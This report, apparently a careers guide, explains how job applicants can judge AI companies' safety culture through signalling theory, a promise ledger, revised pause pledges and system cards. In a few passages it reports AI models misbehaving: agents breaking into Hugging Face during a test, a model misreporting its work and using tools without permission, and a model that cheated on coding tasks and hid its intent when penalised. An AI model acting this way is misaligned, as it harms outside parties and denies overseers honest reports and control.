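# How job candidates assess an AI company's safety culture before accepting a role

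## What safety culture means and why applicants struggle to see it

An organisation's safety culture consists of the shared habits and priorities that determine what its staff and leaders do when safety conflicts with speed or profit. People with job offers from companies that build advanced AI often want to judge that culture before they accept, because their work could help make dangerous systems safer or help bring them about sooner. The company's managers know what happened the last time a bad test result threatened a launch date, while the applicant has a careers page, published documents and a few hours of interviews, nearly all of which the company wrote or arranged.

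The employers in this report are frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train some of the most capable AI models. They publish a good deal about safety, including safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies use different names for it, including "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". A system card is a report that a company publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some cards are very long. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public.

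Companies also have a commercial reason to appear careful. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past industrial disasters, reports that competition for AI developers is fierce and that leading experts do change employers over how seriously they think a firm takes safety. A careless company that needs to hire therefore has as much reason to reassure candidates as a careful one.

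### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined it in a report on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion, but did not define it until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The definition was the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Safety was to be an overriding priority, ahead of production and project schedules where necessary. Other industries have since written their own definitions. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists "The way we do things around here" as one of them and notes that no universal definition exists.

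Chernobyl shows why the group wanted a term for something other than rules. When the IAEA group re-examined the accident in 1992, it found that Soviet regulations had contained many of the right requirements but that nobody had enforced them. Staff had permission to switch off the emergency core cooling system for a test, but they left it off for much longer than the test needed while the reactor ran at half power. When the operators could not reach the power level in the test plan, they changed the plan on the spot and continued. Engineers at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could at first increase its power, but no one corrected the fault.

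The 1992 review also shows applicants how even experts can be misled about safety. The group's original report had put most of the blame on the operators, relying on the account that Soviet experts gave at a meeting in Vienna. Those experts had not revealed the flaw in the control rods. With fuller information, the group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the regulatory system, and it withdrew several specific accusations against the operators. The group's members were leading nuclear specialists with official access, but they still got a distorted picture because they depended on what the Soviet experts chose to tell them.

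### Why documents and test scores are not enough

In 1991, the advisory group expected every organisation to respond to a description of good practice by saying, "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for tangible signs of attitudes that nobody can observe directly, such as whether people follow a procedure when a quicker method is available, and how managers talk to staff who are worried that a safety problem is delaying a restart.

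Applicants can't judge a company's safety culture from its written policies alone. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and warned that a company may do more or less internally than it writes down. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document much like a system card), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They conclude that outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it writes down without independent audits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine companies, is harsher on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, rating their stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice.

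Safety culture also differs from the safety of any particular model. A model can pass every test at a company that would have released it even if it had failed. Kroll and colleagues argue that test scores describe a component, while safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machinery around it. They cite Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. The distinction matters to applicants because the current model is already finished, and a new employee will be there for decisions about the next few.

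A safety culture also takes more than allowing staff to speak up. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a few engineers had warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. In Kroll and colleagues' reading, the organisation must have agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive. Outsiders can seldom find out whether a company has made such an agreement, let alone whether it would hold.

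Applicants have to judge a company's safety culture from signals because they lack the access that specialist assessors get. The IAEA's *ASCOT Guidelines* (1994) describe a review by three experts that takes about a week. The experts visit the regulator and the company's headquarters but spend most of their time at the plant, and they question people at every level and compare the answers. The guidelines warn that even comprehensive checks on equipment, documents and procedures may not reveal how strong the culture is. For AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that auditors ask whether an organisation looks for hidden problems before they cause incidents, as well as whether it has safety policies.

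### What makes a signal informative

Here, a signal is anything an applicant can observe that might show how the company will behave. The standard theory of signals began with the employer's side of hiring. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examined how an employer can tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them.

Suppose some applicants would be worth 2 units to the employer and others only 1, and they all look alike at interview. The employer decides to pay 2 to anyone with a certain diploma and 1 to everyone else. Earning the diploma takes 1.5 units of money, time and effort for the less productive applicants, and 0.75 for the more productive ones, who find the study easier.

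- A less productive applicant ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by taking the diploma and 1 by skipping it, and so skips it.
- A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by taking it and 1 by skipping it, and so takes it.

The employer can now tell the two groups apart, even if the course taught nothing useful. If the diploma cost everyone 0.75, everyone would take it and the employer would learn nothing from it. A signal separates good candidates from poor ones only if it costs the good ones less, which Spence called the critical assumption of his model.

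Spence mentioned in a footnote that applicants also know too little about employers, but set that problem aside. His reasoning also applies when the company sends the signals, and it gives a stricter standard than "look for things that cost money". A rich company can build a large testing laboratory whether or not it means to act on the results. But if it gives an outside body the power to delay a launch, a careful company gives up little, since it would have delayed a dangerous launch anyway, while a careless one gives up launches it wanted. For an applicant, a costly signal is one that a careless company would have to give up a lot to imitate. Staging is producing a reassuring signal without the conduct it is supposed to indicate.

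Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that statements of ethical commitment signal intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave better. A large company may still have reason to keep its promises. Unlike Spence's job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, it recruits all the time and may lose future candidates if it breaks its word. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "tying hands" in its 2023 study of signals in AI. The sender makes a public commitment and suffers political, reputational or financial damage if it backs down. That damage occurs only if people notice the breach and care about it, so a vague promise does not bind the company.

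Rosenstock raises two further difficulties. The signals that demand the greatest sacrifice may be ones that no company can send while it is competing, in which case even a careful company won't send them. And once companies know which signals applicants look for, they have a reason to produce those signals whether or not they take safety seriously, so a signal that was informative three years ago may be less informative now.

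### The likelihood ratio

A simple formula captures how much a signal should change an applicant's mind:

likelihood ratio = P(signal, if the company is careful) ÷ P(signal, if the company is careless)

P stands for probability. An applicant multiplies the odds they gave before seeing the signal by the ratio to get the odds they should give afterwards. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the company is "careful" rather than "careless", a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Sorting companies into two types is crude, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The percentages below are illustrations.

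The first kind of signal is one that almost any company can produce, such as publishing a safety framework. Suppose 95% of careful companies publish one and 90% of careless companies do too. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. An applicant who started with a 50% chance that the company is careful would move to about 51%, and rereading the framework's reassuring passages would not raise that further.

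Letting an outside body delay a launch is a signal that is harder to imitate. If 40% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones do it, the ratio is 4, so seeing it moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and raises the applicant's estimate that the company is careful from 50% to 80%. The signal is far more informative than the framework, even though most careful companies in this example do not send it.

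An applicant can learn much more from the absence of a common document than from its presence. With the same figures, 5% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones would publish no framework. The ratio for a missing framework is therefore 0.5, which lowers the estimated chance that the company is careful from 50% to about 33%.

### Testing signals against what companies did later

No one can look up the true percentages for AI companies. The best available substitute is to check whether a signal was right in past cases, which is easy to get wrong.

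An applicant has to be able to see a signal before the company does what the signal is supposed to predict, such as keeping a promise, delaying a release, or punishing someone who objected. An explanation that surfaced only after a scandal would not have helped someone deciding on an offer the year before.

If a safety researcher resigns in protest and the company breaks a safety promise six months later, the resignation looks like a warning. To judge how reliable such warnings are, applicants must also count the protest resignations at companies that kept their promises and the broken promises that no resignation preceded. Similarly, the reactor fault found at Ignalina in 1983 now looks like an obvious warning of the Chernobyl disaster, but Ignalina had the fault and did not explode.

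Even a careful count of past cases will be small. Stelling and colleagues found only twelve companies with published frameworks, the first of which dates from 2023. If good conduct followed a signal only half the time, four companies that sent it would still all behave well one time in sixteen by luck, so a record of four out of four is weaker evidence than it looks. The companies are also not independent cases. They face the same commercial pressure and copy one another's policies, so a single change in the market could push several of them to break similar promises at once. Hindsight makes the count less reliable still, because people search for early signs mainly at companies where something went wrong. Past cases can show that a signal is capable of failing, or suggest that it deserves attention, but they cannot yet supply a reliable percentage for how often good conduct follows it.

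### How the role changes the question

How much an applicant needs to know depends on the job. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful AI systems does good however responsible the company is, and that working in communications "very much isn't" like that.

For example, a security engineer who protects model weights, the files that hold a trained model, can accept a good deal of doubt about a company's leadership. If thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model, the harm does not depend on how well the company was run. The engineer is mainly concerned with whether the security team has the staff and authority to fix the problems it finds.

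A communications officer makes an AI company more trusted, and a capabilities researcher makes its models more powerful. Both jobs do good only if the company deserves the help. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid such roles, and most business and operations jobs, unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to be enthusiastic about its success. Some people would go further and refuse any work that speeds up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. No evidence about safety culture could justify a capabilities job to them, though it might still affect whether they would take a security job.

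80,000 Hours thinks safety researchers can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall, partly because they get access to stronger models and more computing power than outsiders have. But if a safety team's findings never affect a release, much of the team's value lies in what it can publish. A candidate for a safety team needs to learn who reads its results before a launch and whether it may share them outside the company.

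The role can also change during hiring. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reduction jobs try out for other positions. An applicant who has checked only what a security engineer needs to know should look into the company again, more thoroughly, if the offer is for product engineering.

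## Checking a company's safety promises against what it did

Before talking to anyone at the company, an applicant can compare its past promises with what it later did. Most of the evidence is public, but it is hard to find promises precise enough to check.

### Building a promise ledger

A promise ledger is a list of a company's dated safety promises with a verdict on each. It takes four steps.

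1. List the promises. Look in the safety framework, launch announcements, commitments to governments and executives' public statements. Copy the exact words and the date, because companies edit their web pages. Choose the promises before looking up how they turned out, since a search that starts from scandals will turn up mostly broken ones.
2. Note how someone could check each promise. Anyone can see whether a report came out on time, but only staff can see how many chips a team received. Some promises are so vague that even the chief executive could not settle the matter.
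3. Put old and new versions of the safety framework side by side. Look for a "will" that has become an "aim to", for new conditions, and for thresholds that have moved or vanished. Check that the newest version really is the newest. Anthropic brought in version 3.0 of its framework on 24 February 2026, and by 8 July it had reached Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).
4. Mark each promise. "Kept" means there is evidence that the company did what it promised. "Broken" means it did otherwise while the promise still stood, and "weakened" means it changed the words first. "Untestable" means that nothing an outsider could see would settle the question. If a promise depends on an event that has not happened yet, leave it unmarked.

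The five rows below draw on the companies' own documents, on reporting by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and on a study by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

| Promise | How to check it | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% of the computing power it had secured, over four years, for controlling superhuman AI | Only staff could see the allocation | Six sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%; OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 | Broken |
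| Anthropic, October 2024: no training or deployment of models without adequate safeguards | Compare versions of the policy | Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced it with promises that depend on competitors | Weakened |
| OpenAI, April 2025: safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" danger threshold | Company statements, outside inspection | In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work and tightened security when it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold | Kept, by OpenAI's account |
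| Anthropic, February 2026: a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Look for the reports | Reports in February and August 2026 | Kept so far |
| Sixteen companies, 2023–24: "empowering trust and safety teams" | No agreed test | Wang and colleagues found enough public evidence at two companies | Untestable |

A promise marked "kept" in the ledger may still have been carried out poorly, so it helps to add a note on how well the company did what it promised. For example, Anthropic published its August risk report, but in November 2026 the independent evaluator METR judged that the report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up.

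### What the White House study measured

Applicants can use an existing study for part of this check. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues assessed all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the requirement, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

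OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places with scores from 67% to 83%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The scores are less useful to a candidate choosing between frontier companies, because most of the variation is between the Forum's members and the rest.

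The evidence was weakest on protecting model weights, where companies averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with eight scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they empowered their trust and safety teams. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because many of the companies don't make models that generate either and so passed automatically.

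These scores measure public disclosure, so they can understate or overstate what a company did. A company that scores zero may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it, which can be sensible for measures against theft. A company can also earn a point for a small step. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

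The researchers also excluded leaks and press reports, reasoning that companies should control their own scores. That choice matters for OpenAI, which earned the point for advancing AI safety research while, according to people who knew the team's work, it was failing to keep its best-known promise to safety researchers.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. To an applicant at the time, this would have looked like good evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously. Chips can't run safety experiments and train or run products at the same time, so a company that cared little about safety would have had good reason not to make the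 promise, or at least not to keep it.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, after both of its leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share in the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew later reported the New Yorker's finding that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

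The sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the start. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's posts by thanking him and describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development.

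OpenAI might argue that it hadn't broken the promise. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it at the end. On the last reading, OpenAI had until July 2027 to catch up. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. If OpenAI tripled its computing power, 20% of the old amount would be less than 7% of the new.

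"Broken" is still the fairest rating, because OpenAI closed the team it had made the promise to, and none of the sources thought the company was on course to deliver. Outsiders couldn't catch the problem earlier because the promise was loosely worded. An applicant reading the announcement in January 2024 would have found a precise-looking percentage with no yearly schedule and no outside body to check it. A promise of "5% of all our chips every quarter, with the figures published" would have been less impressive but far easier to check.

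### How four companies weakened their pause pledges

A pause pledge is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger threshold. In 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's scorecard found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and several reviewers share its concerns, so candidates have reason to check the verdict against the companies' own texts.

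Anthropic is the clearest case. Its original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk.

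Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the company's commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The only promises that remain from the pause commitment concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

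- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
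- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover the situation in which people most fear a disaster, a close race with at least one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two other companies are about to build a highly capable model at the same time, and one of the others is careless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because one competitor lacks a strong safety case. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic's default was to stop until its safeguards were adequate, though the footnote would have let it lower the requirements if it acknowledged the overall risk. Under version 3.0, it has no such default and has promised no delay in this situation, though it must publish its reasons for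 going ahead.

The definition of "highly capable" may now matter in practice. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that, based on what it expects from future models, it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. An applicant can now ask Anthropic which of the scenarios it believes it is in.

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy also added duties, including the regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review of them.

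Critics answer that the pledge was made for this situation. They argue that everyone in 2023 could foresee that competitors might race ahead, and that a promise to stop means little if it holds only when stopping is easy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Many of them now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

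There is a reasonable case that openly revising a promise should not count as breaking it. Anthropic had always intended the policy to change. It published the new text and its reasons, and it stated that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was not avoiding a pause that the old policy already required. Someone who joined in 2025 because of the old pledge at least found out that it was gone, whereas OpenAI made no such announcement to its superalignment team about the chips it had been promised.

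An applicant who moved countries to join a company because it promised to pause development under certain conditions cannot undo the move if the company drops that promise. Anthropic's policy, for example, does not guarantee any warning. The company promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it can drop a commitment on the day it announces the change.

"Weakened" therefore seems the right mark for Anthropic, since "broken" would treat an announced change the same as a silent failure. But the difference is mostly about honesty. A promise the company can rewrite immediately is only slightly better than no promise for predicting whether it will pause when pausing is expensive. An applicant should give a pause pledge real weight only if changing it takes time or needs the consent of someone outside management.

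OpenAI loosened its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 by adding an exception much like Anthropic's footnote. The framework says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. The framework still requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the "High" threshold, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" threshold.

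Unlike Anthropic's old pledge, OpenAI's rule has been tested in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a different model, Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, along with many smaller jobs. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold and set out the safeguards required for release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month.

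Pausing work is better evidence than a policy document, because OpenAI gave up time and chips. But it is still limited evidence. OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and it began pausing only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. A careless company might have done the same after such an incident. The political pressure came after some of the pauses had started. TechSpot notes that the announcement of 18 August came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework now that models were reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. An applicant should compare whatever replaces the old rules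 with the April 2025 text, especially on what happens at "Critical".

Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive has given much the same reason as Anthropic, suggesting that no single company can slow down without regulation. Because all four companies face the same competition, their weakened pledges are little help to an applicant judging which of them is the most careful.

### Choices that cost the company something

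Safety promises are easy to make, so applicants can learn more from what a company gave up when safety conflicted with its business, provided they also ask what it gained. Three choices from 2026 are worth testing this way.

OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October debut. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about pushing ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The Journal called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

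Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did OpenAI some commercial harm, but the harm was limited. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. By 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all models, so the delay had lasted only weeks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because few businesses want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, least of all from a company whose agents had just broken into someone else's systems. A careless company with good commercial judgement might also have shelved the model. The choice still counts in OpenAI's favour, because it shows that bad test results could stop a planned launch.

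Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, and it gave up sales to everyone else. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It found an unclear practical gain in the model's ability to find flaws but a real jump in its ability to exploit them, about seven months ahead of trend, so the danger was not invented for publicity.

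The restriction also brought Anthropic publicity as the maker of a model too powerful to sell, and close contact with important customers. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore gave up only about two months of wider sales, and less than that if it was short of chips at the time. An applicant might reasonably treat the decision as moderate evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, and look at the later model's safeguards to see whether the company used the time well.

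Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was probably the most expensive of the three. In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. On 26 February Dario Amodei, the chief executive, publicly refused to drop the company's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million. The government's threat to label the company a supply-chain risk was more serious, because it could drive away customers that work with the military. The government carried out the threat, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic went to court.

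The company also benefited from refusing the terms. Its app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days, and the stand may have helped it recruit. But it had heard the threat before it refused and could not have known the public would react so warmly. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted.

Even so, the refusal is evidence about one kind of limit, the kind Anthropic sets for its customers. The company was not refusing all military work. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all seeking it. Anthropic accepted a serious loss to keep its promise about customer limits, but only two days before Amodei's statement it had dropped its unilateral pause pledge because keeping it might have done the company too much harm. The refusal can therefore reassure a candidate joining a team that sets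 rules for customers more than one whose main worry is whether Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model.

### What the law now makes companies publish

California law now requires some of the safety documents a candidate might check. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes any role outside evaluators played.

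SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those reports are confidential. The office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, so an applicant may learn that incidents happened but not at which companies.

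Companies can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They must also report serious incidents to the office, within deadlines that depend on the harm. They have to publish summaries of the frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so job applicants will not see most of what companies give regulators.

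Publishing a safety framework is weaker evidence of a company's care when the law requires it. In the earlier illustration, a published framework had a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If the law leads 99% of both careful and careless companies to publish one, the ratio falls to 1 and having a framework is no longer evidence either way. A missing framework becomes more alarming, because a company covered by the law would be breaking it. Companies below the law's thresholds can still choose whether to publish, so a framework from one of them remains weak evidence.

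The law makes some promises more binding, since a large developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the income from a major model. The penalty also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, and vague promises end up marked "untestable".

Applicants therefore need to notice which document a promise appears in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise handles legal duties, such as those under SB 53, in separate compliance documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company may find it easier to withdraw a promise that appears only in a voluntary document. But a careful company can also use that document to commit to more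 than the law requires, so the most informative rows in a ledger will usually come from there.

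## Reading a company's research, model reports and outside inspections

Frontier AI companies publish research papers, reports on individual models and sometimes the findings of outsiders they allowed to inspect them. An applicant may not be able to judge the science, but can check whether a company publishes unflattering information about itself.

### Research papers

An applicant can learn very little from the number of safety papers a company publishes. One project can produce a paper, a shorter workshop version and a blog post, and a company with more researchers will publish more regardless of what its leaders do with the results. Letting researchers publish also attracts better candidates, because they want published work to their name, and this helps a careless company as much as a careful one.

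Reading a few papers for their findings is more useful. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI researchers reported that one of its reasoning models was cheating on programming tasks and writing out its intention to do so. When they penalised the model for those thoughts, it learned to hide them and often kept cheating. The paper made OpenAI's model look bad and warned other developers against an obvious remedy.

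The paper also appeared ten months after OpenAI closed its superalignment team, so research on controlling models had not ended with the team. Applicants should allow a similar gap when they check whether a line of work continued after the researchers behind it left. Papers take months to appear, so one that comes out a few weeks after a resignation is probably the work of the person who resigned.

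Companies find it easier to publish embarrassing findings about a model than about their own management. A paper on a deceptive model can even be good publicity, since it suggests that the model is clever. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an operational mistake. For 11 months it had run contractors' conversations with its models without its bioweapon filters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, adds that the company downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The disclosure came in one of the regular risk reports that Anthropic's policy requires, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought much of the new information was more than the company had to reveal. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to admit to them all. He came away moderately more positive, assuming it had not left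 out the worst.

The same company can be less candid with a different audience. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

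Applicants should also search for reports that a company has held research back, and read its reply. Two cases from 2025 are worth knowing.

- The Financial Times reported in April that Google DeepMind had made its internal vetting of papers stricter and could hold "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish and that it put out hundreds of papers a year.
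- WIRED reported in December that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research on the harm AI might do to jobs, and that a researcher had left over it. OpenAI answered that it had widened the team's scope. One of its executives had told staff that the company should build solutions to such problems as well as publish on them.

Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and neither was mainly about safety research. Holding back a training method to keep it from competitors is different from hiding a bad safety result. But neither reply rules out that managers blocked a particular paper, because a company that publishes hundreds of papers can still suppress an important one.

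### Reading a system card step by step

Anthropic's long card for Claude Mythos Preview is a good one to practise on because the company changed its release plans for that model.

Candidates can first check when the card was published. Anthropic published it in April 2026, the month it gave the model to selected organisations and about two months before it put a model of the same class on general sale. Outsiders therefore had time to read about the risks before the public could use anything similar. If a card appears weeks after a launch, outsiders can't tell whether the company finished its tests before launching.

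Candidates can next look at what the company tested and how many tasks it used. For instance, Anthropic reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate, but two successes are a bad sign if the danger is AI speeding up its own development.

Candidates can then check who ran each test. Anthropic ran those research tasks itself, so it controlled both the tests and the description of the results. A card is stronger evidence when outsiders have also tested the model and published their own account, since a company may quote only the favorable parts of their findings. METR's *Updates* page lists such accounts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both from evaluations METR ran before release.

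Working out what a card omits is harder. One method is to look for questions that outside experts couldn't answer. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, for example, left unclear how much better the model was at finding software flaws in practice. A card also normally covers a model about to reach customers. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was only for internal use at OpenAI, so no launch would have prompted a card for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, by contrast, has a section on unreleased models.

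Finally, a candidate can check whether any test result changed what the company did, as the hacking results did for Mythos Preview and the alignment tests did for GPT-6.1 Astra. Most cards accompany a release that went ahead, so the changes to look for are smaller ones that the company ties to a particular test, such as a delay, an added safeguard or narrower access. If several cards in a row report no such change, the tests may have little influence on the company's decisions.

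Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the launch was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

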